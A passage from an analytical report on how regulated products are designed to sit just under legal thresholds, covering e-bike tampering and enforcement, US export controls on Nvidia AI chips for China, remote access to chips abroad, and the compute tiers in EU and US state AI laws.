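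British officials share the Wokingham leaflet's strict view that an "off road" mode makes a cycle a motor vehicle, though they acknowledge in *EAPC standards and legal requirements* (2024) that only a court can settle the point. CONEBI takes the same view of EU law. California's 2025 intent test has a similar effect but is harder to apply, because an inspector can see a mode switch but not the manufacturer's intent.

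Part of the dispute is over who is to blame. Mittelstaedt objects to describing these riders as people who tinker with their bicycles. He argues in *Scofflaw Manufacturers Could Be The Downfall of E-bikes* that a customer who taps an app or enters a factory code is using the product as its maker designed it. He is right about vehicles with a built-in fast mode, but the Czech and German figures show that tinkering is also common, at least in Europe, where the large motor makers try to prevent it.

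Riders also mislabel their own e-bikes. In Marin County, north of San Francisco, new ordinances bar children under 16 from riding Class 2 e-bikes. According to Mittelstaedt, some riders have replaced their Class 2 stickers with Class 1 stickers, which has confused police. Agrawal and Fang found class stickers for sale online, so a sticker is weak evidence of an e-bike's class.

### The counts at Californian schools

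The strongest evidence that overpowered machines are common comes from counts at school bicycle racks. Agrawal and Fang report 2025 counts at 19 middle and high schools in Marin and San Mateo counties. Of the 487 electric two-wheelers counted, 428 (88%) did not appear to be legal e-bikes. The share was nearly the same in both counties. A separate count at a Palo Alto high school found 52 machines outside the legal e-bike classes and seven legal e-bikes.

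Mittelstaedt, a retired lawyer who co-founded the advocacy group E-Bike Access, led the counts at the 19 schools, with help from a county school-travel programme in San Mateo. The observers noted each machine's sticker, brand and model and looked up its specifications, but didn't measure speed or motor power. They would therefore count a bicycle that was legal when sold as legal even if its owner had removed the limiter, and a switchable one as illegal even if the child riding it never went above 20 mph.

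The counts are good evidence of which models were parked at those schools. An advocate against illegal machines had a stake in the result, but other people can check a brand and model fairly easily. Agrawal took the photographs used in the Palo Alto count, but Mittelstaedt analysed them.

The 88% figure comes from two counties where e-bikes had become popular for the school run and many residents already worried about reckless riding, so it doesn't show that 88% of all e-bikes are illegal. Teenagers also benefit unusually from the lower regulatory tier because many are too young for a driving licence, whereas an adult who wants a fast two-wheeler can buy a motorcycle.

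Sales figures suggest a lower share of illegal machines. Agrawal and Fang cite a market-research estimate that 43% of the devices sold in 2024 were Class 1. If that is right, illegal machines made up at most 57% of sales, and less once the legal Class 2 and Class 3 models are subtracted. But the estimate may rely on sellers' own labels, in which case the illegal share could be above 57%. The same researchers found that devices with motors above 750 watts were the fastest-growing part of the market.

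The Xyber's advertised power, eight times the limit, is not typical of the machines in school bike racks. At seven middle schools in another Bay Area district, a safety group counted 157 machines outside the legal e-bike classes in February 2025, 202 in May and 205 in October. The number is evidently growing, although warmer weather may explain part of the rise in May.

### Enforcement from the border to the road

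Customs officers can stop an illegal model before anyone buys it. Australia loosened its import standard for high-powered models in 2021 to reduce red tape, and importers brought in vehicles supposedly for private land. Pojani and Buning report that most ended up in public places. Australians bought about 9,000 e-bikes in 2017 and are forecast to buy close to 300,000 in 2026. The looser standard was only one reason for the growth, and many of these e-bikes are legal.

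The government restored a stricter standard in late 2025. Thousands of overpowered machines were already in the country, so a border rule will take years to have its full effect. It also doesn't stop people from removing the limiter on a legal import. But one decision at a port can cover a whole container of vehicles, while police have to find them one by one.

New York has concentrated on shops, and its police have published results.

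| Period | Shops inspected | Vehicles seized | Seized per inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 to end of 2022 | 32 | 158 | 4.9 |
| 2023 | 89 | 27 | 0.3 |
| 2024 | 263 | 11 | 0.04 |
| January to September 2025 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The counts come from Streetsblog NYC, and the last column divides seizures by inspections. Police attribute the fall to better compliance. Shops probably became more careful, especially as the city's consumer agency has also issued more than 70 summonses since September 2023. But police may have inspected the most suspicious shops first, in which case seizures per visit would have fallen anyway as they moved on to ordinary shops. The two follow-up visits in 2025 are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

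Sales may also have moved online. Streetsblog NYC found that neither agency was stopping internet retailers from delivering illegal machines to New Yorkers' homes. In Britain, a parliamentary group proposed in June 2025 that online marketplaces become legally accountable for unsafe listings. It also wanted delivery companies to check couriers' bicycles and give riders workers' rights, according to Cycling Scotland. Unlike inspections, better pay and conditions would weaken one motive for tampering.

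California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 1167 on September 30, 2026. According to Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *California signs into law legislation to differentiate e-motos from e-bikes* (2026), the law defines high-powered "e-motos" and makes it illegal to market them as e-bikes. Sellers of electric mopeds and motor-driven cycles must also give buyers a standard disclosure. Newton (2026), in *Newsom Signs SB 1167, Drawing a Clearer Line Between E-Bikes and E-Motos*, writes that bicycle and safety advocates considered the bill the best of the session's many e-bike bills.

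A bill analysis from the California Assembly Transportation Committee shows how such a rule can work without proof of intent. The rule it describes excludes from the e-bike classes any vehicle whose motor exceeds 750 watts or that the manufacturer intends to be modifiable beyond that limit. Advertising an excluded vehicle as an e-bike counts as a misleading statement under the state's business code. The analysis also describes a wider legal category, motor-driven cycles, which includes electric vehicles below 3,750 watts and would give at least some overpowered machines a legal class.

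It is too early to know whether this will reduce illegal sales. Meanwhile, California has kept adding rules for riders. Another new law lets San Mateo County restrict teenagers' access to e-bikes (La, 2026, *Deadly e-bike crashes shaped 3 new California safety laws*).

Software controls have had mixed results. After Super73 removed the faster modes from its app, third-party apps that restored them soon appeared. Agrawal and Fang found reviewers who had switched to those apps to get the modes back. The change still had some value, because buyers now have to look for a way around the limit and can no longer regard the fast modes as an official feature.

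Pojani and Buning propose requiring importers to prove that nobody can alter an e-bike's software without authentication from the manufacturer. They point to Queensland's anti-tampering laws for heavy trucks as a model. Authentication would block many changes to stored settings. It would do less against a false speed signal, because sending one doesn't require changing the software.

Police can catch both derestricted bicycles and vehicles that were never legal through roadside checks, if they have a way to test them. Cycling Scotland reports that Dutch police now routinely test suspicious e-bikes, and that owners face immediate fines or confiscation. New York's officers rely more on recognising illegal machines, and Steve Vaccaro, a lawyer for crash victims, told Streetsblog NYC that expecting them to do even that was a "huge lift". The police department declined to say how many machines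 it had seized from individual riders.

Roadside enforcement can also punish buyers who did not mean to break a rule. New York City caps Class 3 e-bikes at 25 mph, but manufacturers build them for the usual American limit of 28 mph. According to Vaccaro, a rider who buys one in good faith is operating an uninsured motor vehicle and may be unable to claim from the city's scheme for people injured by uninsured drivers.

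Import and shop controls seem the most efficient way to stop vehicles that are illegal from the start, because a single seller may supply hundreds of riders. Detecting removed limiters requires tests on the road, supported by limiters that are tedious to bypass. Of these measures, only New York's shop inspections have a published series of results, and those results can't show whether fewer illegal machines are on the street.

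### What injury records can show

Police in California attributed 43 crashes to e-bikes in 2020 and 961 in 2024, compared with 10,372 crashes involving ordinary bicycles in 2024. The rise is partly due to more riding and partly due to officers' growing familiarity with a reporting code that the state introduced only in 2017.

E-bike injuries appear more severe than ordinary bicycle injuries in some records but not in others. Agrawal and Fang found that Californian hospitals admitted 17% of emergency patients hurt on e-bikes in 2023 and 11% of those hurt on ordinary bicycles. National data for 2020 to 2024 show a smaller gap, 16% against 13%. The gap disappears for injuries on streets, where 17% of e-bike patients and 18% of other cyclists were admitted. But in New York City, police recorded one e-bike death for every 49 injuries, compared with one for every 528 on ordinary bicycles and one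 for every 36 on motorcycles.

A ratio so close to the motorcycle figure suggests that many of the machines were effectively motorcycles, though heavy use by delivery workers in dense traffic may also contribute. The records don't identify the machines well enough to tell. Only four US states have a separate code for e-bikes on their crash forms, and records almost never include the e-bike's class. Agrawal and Fang reviewed more than 200 studies, and none specified which types of e-bike it covered.

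The same problem affects hospital research reported in the news. A study in the *Journal of Emergency Medicine* found that riders of e-bikes or illegally modified bikes were 41% more likely than other cyclists to injure their head or neck in a crash. road.cc, a cycling news site, reports that the researchers linked the higher risk to more drinking and less helmet use. Adam Tranter, a former cycling and walking commissioner for the West Midlands, objected that hospitals use "e-bike" as a catch-all term.

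One published death rate for injured e-bike riders in the United States is hard to believe. Pojani and Buning write that 11% of them die, compared with 0.3% of injured pedal cyclists. In the national emergency-room sample that Agrawal and Fang analysed, two of 3,179 e-bike patients died. At a rate of 11%, about 350 would have died. Emergency-room records leave out people who die at the scene, but that can't plausibly explain the difference.

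If illegal machines account for many of the serious crashes, current records make legal e-bikes look more dangerous than they are. Limited evidence comes from Orange County, California, where the sheriff's department records the manufacturer and sometimes the model. A high proportion of crashes there appear to involve either throttle-driven Class 2 e-bikes or machines outside the classes. The risk per mile is still unknown because nobody knows how far people ride each kind.

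A legislature that acts on the combined figures could easily restrict the wrong vehicles. Tighter age limits for legal e-bikes would do little to stop people who already ignore the rules and ride 35 mph machines. Better enforcement wouldn't prevent every death either. Agrawal and Fang searched news reports from 2019 to mid-2025 and found that 70% of fatal e-bike crashes involved a motor vehicle.

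### Whether the cap is too low

Tampering might also suggest that Europe's 25 km/h cap is too strict. A fit cyclist on an ordinary bicycle can go faster, and traffic at 50 km/h passes at twice the e-bike's speed. Raising the cap to California's 32 km/h would remove the reason to tamper for riders who want to go only a little faster. It would also let police concentrate on the fastest machines.

It isn't clear how many riders would benefit. In British Columbia, where motors may assist up to 32 km/h (20 mph), researchers observed 1,032 e-bikes on off-street paths in Vancouver. Agrawal and Fang report that the average speed was about 22 km/h (13.9 mph) and that 7% were going faster than 20 mph. Most of those riders would seldom have noticed the European limit there, though they might on an open road.

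California's caps of 20 and 28 mph are higher than Europe's, but they have not ended the problem there. Someone who buys a 35 mph machine wants more speed than either cap allows, and would probably still want it if the limit rose by a few miles per hour. Other differences complicate the comparison with Europe, because American sellers have openly advertised fast modes while Europe's large motor makers have fought them. A fair test would compare tampering rates under different caps, but the Czech and German estimates come from countries with the same cap.

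The cap also protects people who don't ride e-bikes, including pedestrians on shared paths, and a tampering rate doesn't measure their interests. Europeans who want assistance up to 45 km/h can already buy a speed pedelec and meet the legal requirements for a moped. Agrawal and Fang want California to move in the same direction by treating low-power e-bikes as bicycles and high-power ones as mopeds. They also recommend tightening the present 750-watt cap by defining it as a limit on peak power. Only the strongest professional cyclists can sustain 750 watts for even a minute.

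On this evidence, the case for raising Europe's cap is weak. A modest increase would probably bring some riders who modify their e-bikes slightly within the law, but it would do little about the vehicles that cause the most concern.

New Zealand instead limits an e-bike's motor to 300 watts and sets no maximum assisted speed. By the formula above, such a motor and a rider supplying 100 watts would reach about 35 km/h on level ground, where air resistance limits their speed. An owner would have no speed setting to unlock, and to go much faster would have to fit a more powerful motor, unless the maker had already fitted one and used software to limit it to 300 watts.

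## AI chips built to export-control limits

Since October 2022 the US government has restricted exports of fast AI chips to China. It published the limits as numbers, and Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, responded to each of two successive versions by making chips for China that met them. Officials reviewed most licence applications with a presumption of denial, so exceeding the limits meant losing nearly the whole Chinese market. Nvidia therefore had reason to give up a great deal of capability to stay within them.

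### Two conditions and a slower link

Developers spread a large training run over thousands of chips, so a chip's value for training depends both on how fast it calculates and on how fast it exchanges data with its neighbours. The first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), tested both. The bureau, or BIS, is the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. A chip needed a licence for China if it met two conditions at once:

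- its connections to other chips could carry 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, counting both directions;
- its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers, came to 4,800 or more.

Chips perform more operations per second on shorter numbers, and multiplying the rate by bit length roughly cancels this out. In the rule's example, 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers both score 4,800.

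Nvidia's A100, then widely used for AI training, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 4,992, or 4% above the threshold. Its link runs at 600 GB/s, exactly the threshold for link speed, so officials evidently set both thresholds with the A100 in mind.

The rule applied only to chips that met both the processing and link-speed thresholds, so a maker could avoid it by reducing whichever mattered less. By November 2022 Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with the link cut to 400 GB/s. In March 2023 it cut the newer H100's link from 900 to 400 GB/s and called the result the H800. The H800 was exempt even though its processing score was more than three times the threshold.

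Regulators probably included the link condition to avoid restricting consumer products. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, also scored above 4,800, but it lacked a fast link and was poorly suited to building a supercomputer. A limit on processing speed alone would have covered it.

The rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the listed link speed, so a software setting like the one in an e-bike's controller would not have been enough to exempt a chip. Nvidia told Reuters that nobody could program the A800 to exceed the limit.

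The export-control rule relied on chipmakers' own figures, taking a chip's speed to be the highest one in the maker's manual or brochure. It specified the figure for "dense" calculations, because some chips can skip zeros and their makers then advertise twice the speed. This made the rule easy to administer, since anyone with a brochure could classify a chip, but it didn't require anyone outside the company to test one.

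### Processing performance and density

BIS replaced the test a year later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the old paragraph and put two simpler ones in its place, with no link condition. They use two quantities:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform per second, in trillions. Each step counts as two operations, so TPP equals the 2022 score. A die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. The applicable area, in square millimetres, includes only dies with modern three-dimensional transistors, so a maker can't lower the density by adding cheap silicon with older transistors.

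For chips that makers design or market for data centres, the thresholds are:

| TPP | Performance density | Exports to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS, which can then require a licence |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS, which can then require a licence |

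In its summary of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security described the density threshold as a way to "preempt future workarounds". The obvious workaround was to sell smaller chips. A maker that cut an H100 design into quarters would get four chips with a TPP of about 4,000 each, below the 4,800 threshold, and a customer could buy four times as many. But the smaller chips would be as dense as the original, so they would still be restricted under the second row of the table. To get below the density limits, a maker has to spread a modest amount of processing over a large area of expensive silicon.

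A chip with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 falls outside both tiers only if its density is below 1.6, which takes more than 1,500 mm² of silicon. A single die cannot be that large, because chip factories can print at most about 858 mm² in one exposure. The fastest single-die chip that a company could ship to China without notifying regulators therefore had a TPP just under 2,400 and needed a die of about 750 mm² to keep its density below 3.2.

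Nvidia's H20 fits this description, and reports of it appeared in November 2023, within a month of the rule's publication. The table uses Nvidia's published figures for its data-centre modules, and the speeds are for dense 16-bit arithmetic. Nvidia has not published the H20's die area, but analysts generally think it is the H100's die with much of the arithmetic capacity disabled.

| Chip | Trillion operations per second | TPP | Die (mm²) | Density | Link (GB/s) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
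|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.04 | 600 | 80 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,800 | 814 | 19.4 | 900 | 80 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 900 | 96 | 4,000 |

The H20's TPP is 1.3% below the threshold of 2,400, and its density is 9% below the threshold of 3.2. One chip can't form a statistical cluster, but there is little doubt that the H20 was designed to stay under the limit, because its TPP is so close to it and the chip was made for one country and appeared weeks after the rule.

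Nvidia did something similar with a gaming card. The 2023 rule restricted consumer chips only if their TPP was 4,800 or more, and the RTX 4090's was about 5,300. In December 2023 Nvidia launched a version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

### What the formula left out

The H20 has only 15% of the H100's processing performance, but it has more memory and higher memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read its own memory. Neither rule counted these. The link test in the 2022 rule expressly excluded data moving to and from "volatile memories", and TPP and density depend only on arithmetic and silicon area. After BIS dropped the link condition, Nvidia could also restore the full 900 GB/s link, which it had reduced in the H800.

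Memory bandwidth matters because a language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each token. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each takes up 70 GB. An H100 can read 3,350 GB per second, so it can generate at most about 48 tokens per second for a single user. The H20's limit is about 57 tokens per second.

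Arithmetic hardly limits the H20's speed when it serves one user. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 billion operations per token, two for each parameter. At 8-bit precision the H20 performs 296 trillion operations per second, enough for about 2,100 tokens per second, but it would spend most of its time waiting for data from memory.

The H100 regains its advantage when a company serves many people at once, because a chip can read each parameter once and use it for every user. In this simplified example, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 simultaneous users and the H100 at about 295. Long conversations favor the H20 again, because the chip also has to store and reread each user's text so far. After loading the model, the H20 has 26 GB left to store that text, while the H100 has only 10 GB.

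Training, by contrast, processes huge batches of text together, and its speed is usually limited by how fast the chip can do arithmetic. A developer would therefore need nearly seven H20s to replace one H100. The 2023 formula restricted training fairly well but left Chinese companies with a good chip for running models. The distinction between training and running models has since become less clear, because much of the work in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, is generating text. The model writes many answers and learns from those that score well.

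In December 2024 BIS restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor. The restriction exempted memory already packaged with a permitted processor, so Chinese customers could still get 96 GB of it with every H20.

### How long the chips were on sale, and what DeepSeek did with them

Nvidia sold the A800 for about eleven months and the H800 for about seven. The government ended sales of both in October 2023, when it told Nvidia to apply the new limits immediately instead of on the official date in November. Nvidia sold the H20 for longer, from early 2024 to April 2025.

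Unit figures are estimates. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to sell more than a million H20s in China in 2024, worth about $12 billion. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2023 that Chinese internet companies had ordered $5 billion worth of the earlier chips, including about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year.

The best-documented use of a chip built to the limit is the training of V3, a model from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, on 2,048 H800s. The company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a total of 2.79 million chip-hours, equivalent to 57 days on the full cluster, and a cost of $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The estimate excludes earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek then built R1, the reasoning model that made the company famous in January 2025, on top of V3. It later reported that this additional training used 512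 H800s and cost $294,000.

Skilled engineers could work around the slower link. DeepSeek's programmers had the chips calculate and communicate at the same time, and limited how widely the model could send each token across the cluster. They also reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units, about 15%, for managing communication. Some of that would have been necessary on H100s too, so 15% is only a rough guide to the processing capacity lost to the restriction. That loss is small, given that the rule was meant to keep such chips out of China.

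V3 also shows that a gap in export rules can matter long after officials close it. DeepSeek trained the model on H800s about a year after the chip went off the market. Export rules can stop new shipments, but chips already in Chinese data centres keep working for years.

There is much less evidence about the H20's role at DeepSeek. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had ordered many H20s, which would make sense for serving users. But DeepSeek wrote around the same time that its online service ran V3 and R1 on H800s, and its training reports for the two models don't list H20s either.

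However, H20s could have trained V3. Repeating the training in the same 57 days at the same efficiency would have taken about 13,700 chips, just over 1% of estimated H20 sales for 2024, and used more electricity and space. A limit on each chip does not limit the total computing power a buyer can assemble. Buyers exploited the same weakness in the supercomputer controls of the 1990s by linking permitted machines.

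### Control by letter

Besides publishing limits, BIS can tell a company directly that a particular product needs a licence, without changing the rule for everyone. In August 2022, weeks before the first rule appeared, it sent Nvidia a letter that stopped exports of the A100 and H100 to China.

The US government tightened its limits on chip exports to China again on April 9, 2025, when it notified Nvidia of a new license requirement. According to Nvidia's disclosure to investors, the requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link bandwidth or a combination of the two, features that the 2023 formula didn't count. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter before the notice took effect, and it wrote off $4.5 billion for inventory and purchase commitments that it could no longer use.

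A company can't easily design around a letter because it doesn't know in advance where the limit will fall. A letter can also cover a product that passes every written test. But letters aren't always quick, and the one on the H20 came about 17 months after the chip became public knowledge. A letter also binds only the company that receives it, and that company's rivals and customers may have to learn of it from the press. Officials don't have to explain a letter publicly, so they can withdraw it as easily as they send it.

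Three months later, the government reversed itself and assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In August 2025, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. By then, Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip. Nvidia reported H20 sales of only about $50 million for the quarter that ended in October.

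### The H200 and trade in December 2026

In December 2025, eight months after the government stopped sales of the H20 by letter, President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, with 141 GB of memory and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. Its TPP is about 15,800, or 6.7 times the H20's. It has the same link speed as the H20 and is better on every other measure.

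BIS published the resulting rule in the Federal Register (2026) on January 15. It moved some chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 is well under both limits. The other chip the rule names, AMD's MI325X, has a TPP of about 20,900, within half a percent of the limit. AMD had designed it long before the rule existed, so this time officials set the limit to fit the chip.

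The rule is much harder to game than its predecessors. It limits memory bandwidth as well as processing performance, and a chip that exceeds either limit loses the benefit. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment before export, so BIS no longer relies on the maker's specifications. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, which excludes new chips designed to fall just under the limits. Shipments to China may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to American customers, so a chip made only for China could never qualify.

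The weak point is now the discretion of the officials who review each application. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler pressed staff to speed up approvals.

Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that exports of H200s had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By August, the obstacle was mainly Chinese import restrictions. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that Beijing was admitting limited numbers and that most of each company's American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland.

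On November 17, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China and had no current plans to resume. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that she gave no reason. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of these chips in the quarter that ended October 25. The US government had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s.

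The same article repeats a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales of $2.4 billion. At an assumed $25,000 to $30,000 per chip, those sales would cover between 80,000 and 96,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost at least $15 billion. Nvidia may not have counted most of them as sold yet, or the 600,000 figure may be too high.

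As of early December 2026, American companies can still apply for a licence to sell the H200 to China, but Nvidia isn't shipping it and the Chinese government is restricting imports. Licence applications for faster chips, such as Nvidia's current Blackwell generation, still face a presumption of denial. Smugglers also bring some chips into China, evading the controls outright.

### Compliance or circumvention

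Nvidia defended the A800 by saying it met the government's "clear test". It did, and no one has seriously argued that the A800, H800 or H20 broke the rule in force when Nvidia sold them. A company has to be able to plan, and it can't design a chip to satisfy an unwritten intention. Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, also argued that conceding the Chinese market was a disservice to the United States, as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). On this view, Chinese developers who can't buy Nvidia's chips will build on Chinese ones.

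Critics call the chips circumvention because the rule's purpose was public. In the 2022 text, BIS said it wanted to limit China's ability to obtain advanced computing chips and develop AI for military and surveillance uses. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around the rule's limit in a way that enabled AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day." The H20 was still on sale when she left office in January 2025.

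Others reply that regulators publish limits so that companies can design products to meet them. If officials accept a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,368, a chip with that TPP is what they asked for, and they have little reason to object that it is useful. This argument is persuasive for slower bicycles and lighter drones.

Whether it is persuasive for a chip depends on what the maker gave up. With the A800 and H800, Nvidia reduced link speed but kept all the capacity for AI arithmetic, and DeepSeek's results suggest that this did little to serve the rule's purpose. Those two chips fit Yew and colleagues' description of avoision well. The H20 is a mixed case. Nvidia gave up 85% of the H100's processing performance, which was a real sacrifice and the one the 2023 formula required. It then added memory, which the formula did not count, and so recovered much of the chip's value for running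 models.

The drafters bear most of the responsibility for the first gap. Their rule covered only chips that met two conditions, so makers could avoid it by dropping whichever was easier to give up, and BIS took a year to change it. It has also become harder to argue that Nvidia defeated American policy with the H20, since the government later approved the H200, which is more than six times as powerful. That approval doesn't prove the H20 was harmless, because the government's aims had changed to include tariff revenue and market share.

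Beijing's reluctance to allow imports of the H200 at least partly weakens Huang's argument. If China limits purchases even when Washington permits them, allowing more sales won't keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia. Huang could answer that Beijing wants its own supply because of three years of American restrictions, and the sales figures don't show which explanation is right.

### Renting chips abroad

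A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it. It can rent time on chips in, say, a Malaysian data centre, send its data over the internet and get back the trained model or the answers. The limits on TPP and density didn't constrain such a customer, who could rent Nvidia's fastest chips.

This was lawful because export rules apply to goods, software and technology that move from one place to another. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, traces the position to a January 2009 BIS opinion, which concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014, still years before the chip controls.

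A Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries, according to the bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The announcement adds that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the rule and provided its text. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

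The rule still regulates shipments of goods. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who ships controlled chips anywhere in the world needs a licence if they know a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. The rule also covers later changes of use, so an operator can't import chips for local customers and then switch to Chinese customers.

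The threshold of 12 million TPP is equivalent to about 760 H100s. DeepSeek's cluster for V3 was well above that, at 32 million. But the threshold limits computing speed, not total computing. A Chinese company that rented 750 H100s could complete V3's 2.79 million chip-hours of training in about five months. That would be slow for a leading developer in 2026 but practical for a smaller one.

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that operators have linked to work as one. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to check whether these count together and to consider separating Chinese customers from the rest. Operators therefore have a reason to keep their sites unconnected, or at least to describe them as unconnected.

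BIS also extended ordinary licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion, but exempted American-owned users. This may matter more than the threshold, because it gives officials a say before the chips arrive and doesn't depend on what an exporter knows about future tenants. The investment bank Jefferies forecasts that the new rules could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion of data-centre revenue in the next year, according to Technopolis News. Even the lower figure is more than four times the annual rate of Nvidia's recent licensed sales to China. If the forecast is roughly right, the offshore route had become far more important than the licensed one.

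Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS has limited means of enforcing this against chips that legally left the United States years ago. The main threat is that operators who ignore the deadline won't be able to buy the next generation of chips.

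## What AI laws count when they set a tier

AI laws, unlike the export rules for chips, set their tiers by training compute, and the American ones also test company size. How easily a developer can stay in a lower tier depends on which compute and whose revenue the law counts.

The table shows the tiers that are in force or soon will be. The EU rows are based on the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission will apply the AI Act. The other rows are based on three state laws: the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025); the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act before it took effect; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315. In EU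 law, a general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and other firms can build it into their products. "Systemic risk" means large-scale harm specific to the most advanced of these models.

| Tier | Threshold | What goes into the count | Revenue test | Duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model (since August 2025) | Over 10²³ FLOP, and the model generates language, or images or video from text | Computing that directly updates the model's parameters | None | Technical documentation, information for firms that build on the model, copyright policy, public summary of training content | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
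| EU, systemic risk (since August 2025) | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | All computing that contributes to the model's capabilities, including later training and private synthetic data | None | As above, plus notice to the Commission, model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | As above |
| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | Over 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations | Original training run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | Over $500 million a year, with affiliates, for the fuller duties | All developers: transparency report at release, incident reports within 15 days. Large developers: published safety framework, summaries of risk assessments | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
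| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As California | As California | As California | As California, but incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also file a disclosure statement | $1 million, then $3 million per repeat violation, large developers only |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | As California | As California | As California | As New York, plus a yearly independent audit; the audit and framework duties start in 2028 | As New York |

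The Commission gained the power to impose these fines on August 2, 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also evaluate models and restrict their access to the market. The Act's better-known maximum of €35 million or 7% of revenue applies to other breaches, such as prohibited uses of AI. Even so, a developer with revenue of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million in the EU, compared with $3 million for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois.

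The states' figure of 10²⁶ operations comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than that. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A later Trump order created a voluntary scheme for advanced models but named no compute figure, leaving the choice to the director of the National Security Agency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The same client alert estimates that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

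### An indication and a presumption

Neither EU threshold is absolute. The Commission treats 10²³ FLOP only as an indication that a model is general-purpose. It chose that figure because developers typically use about that much computing to train a billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. A model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and an unusually versatile model counts as general-purpose even if its training took less than 10²³.

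Above 10²⁵, the Act presumes that a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A developer can contest this but must supply evidence, such as benchmark results, and the extra duties apply while the Commission decides. The developer can't avoid the upper tier by arguing that its safeguards make the model safe. The Commission can also put a model below 10²⁵ in the upper tier if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, so stopping at 9.9 × 10²⁴ doesn't guarantee lighter duties.

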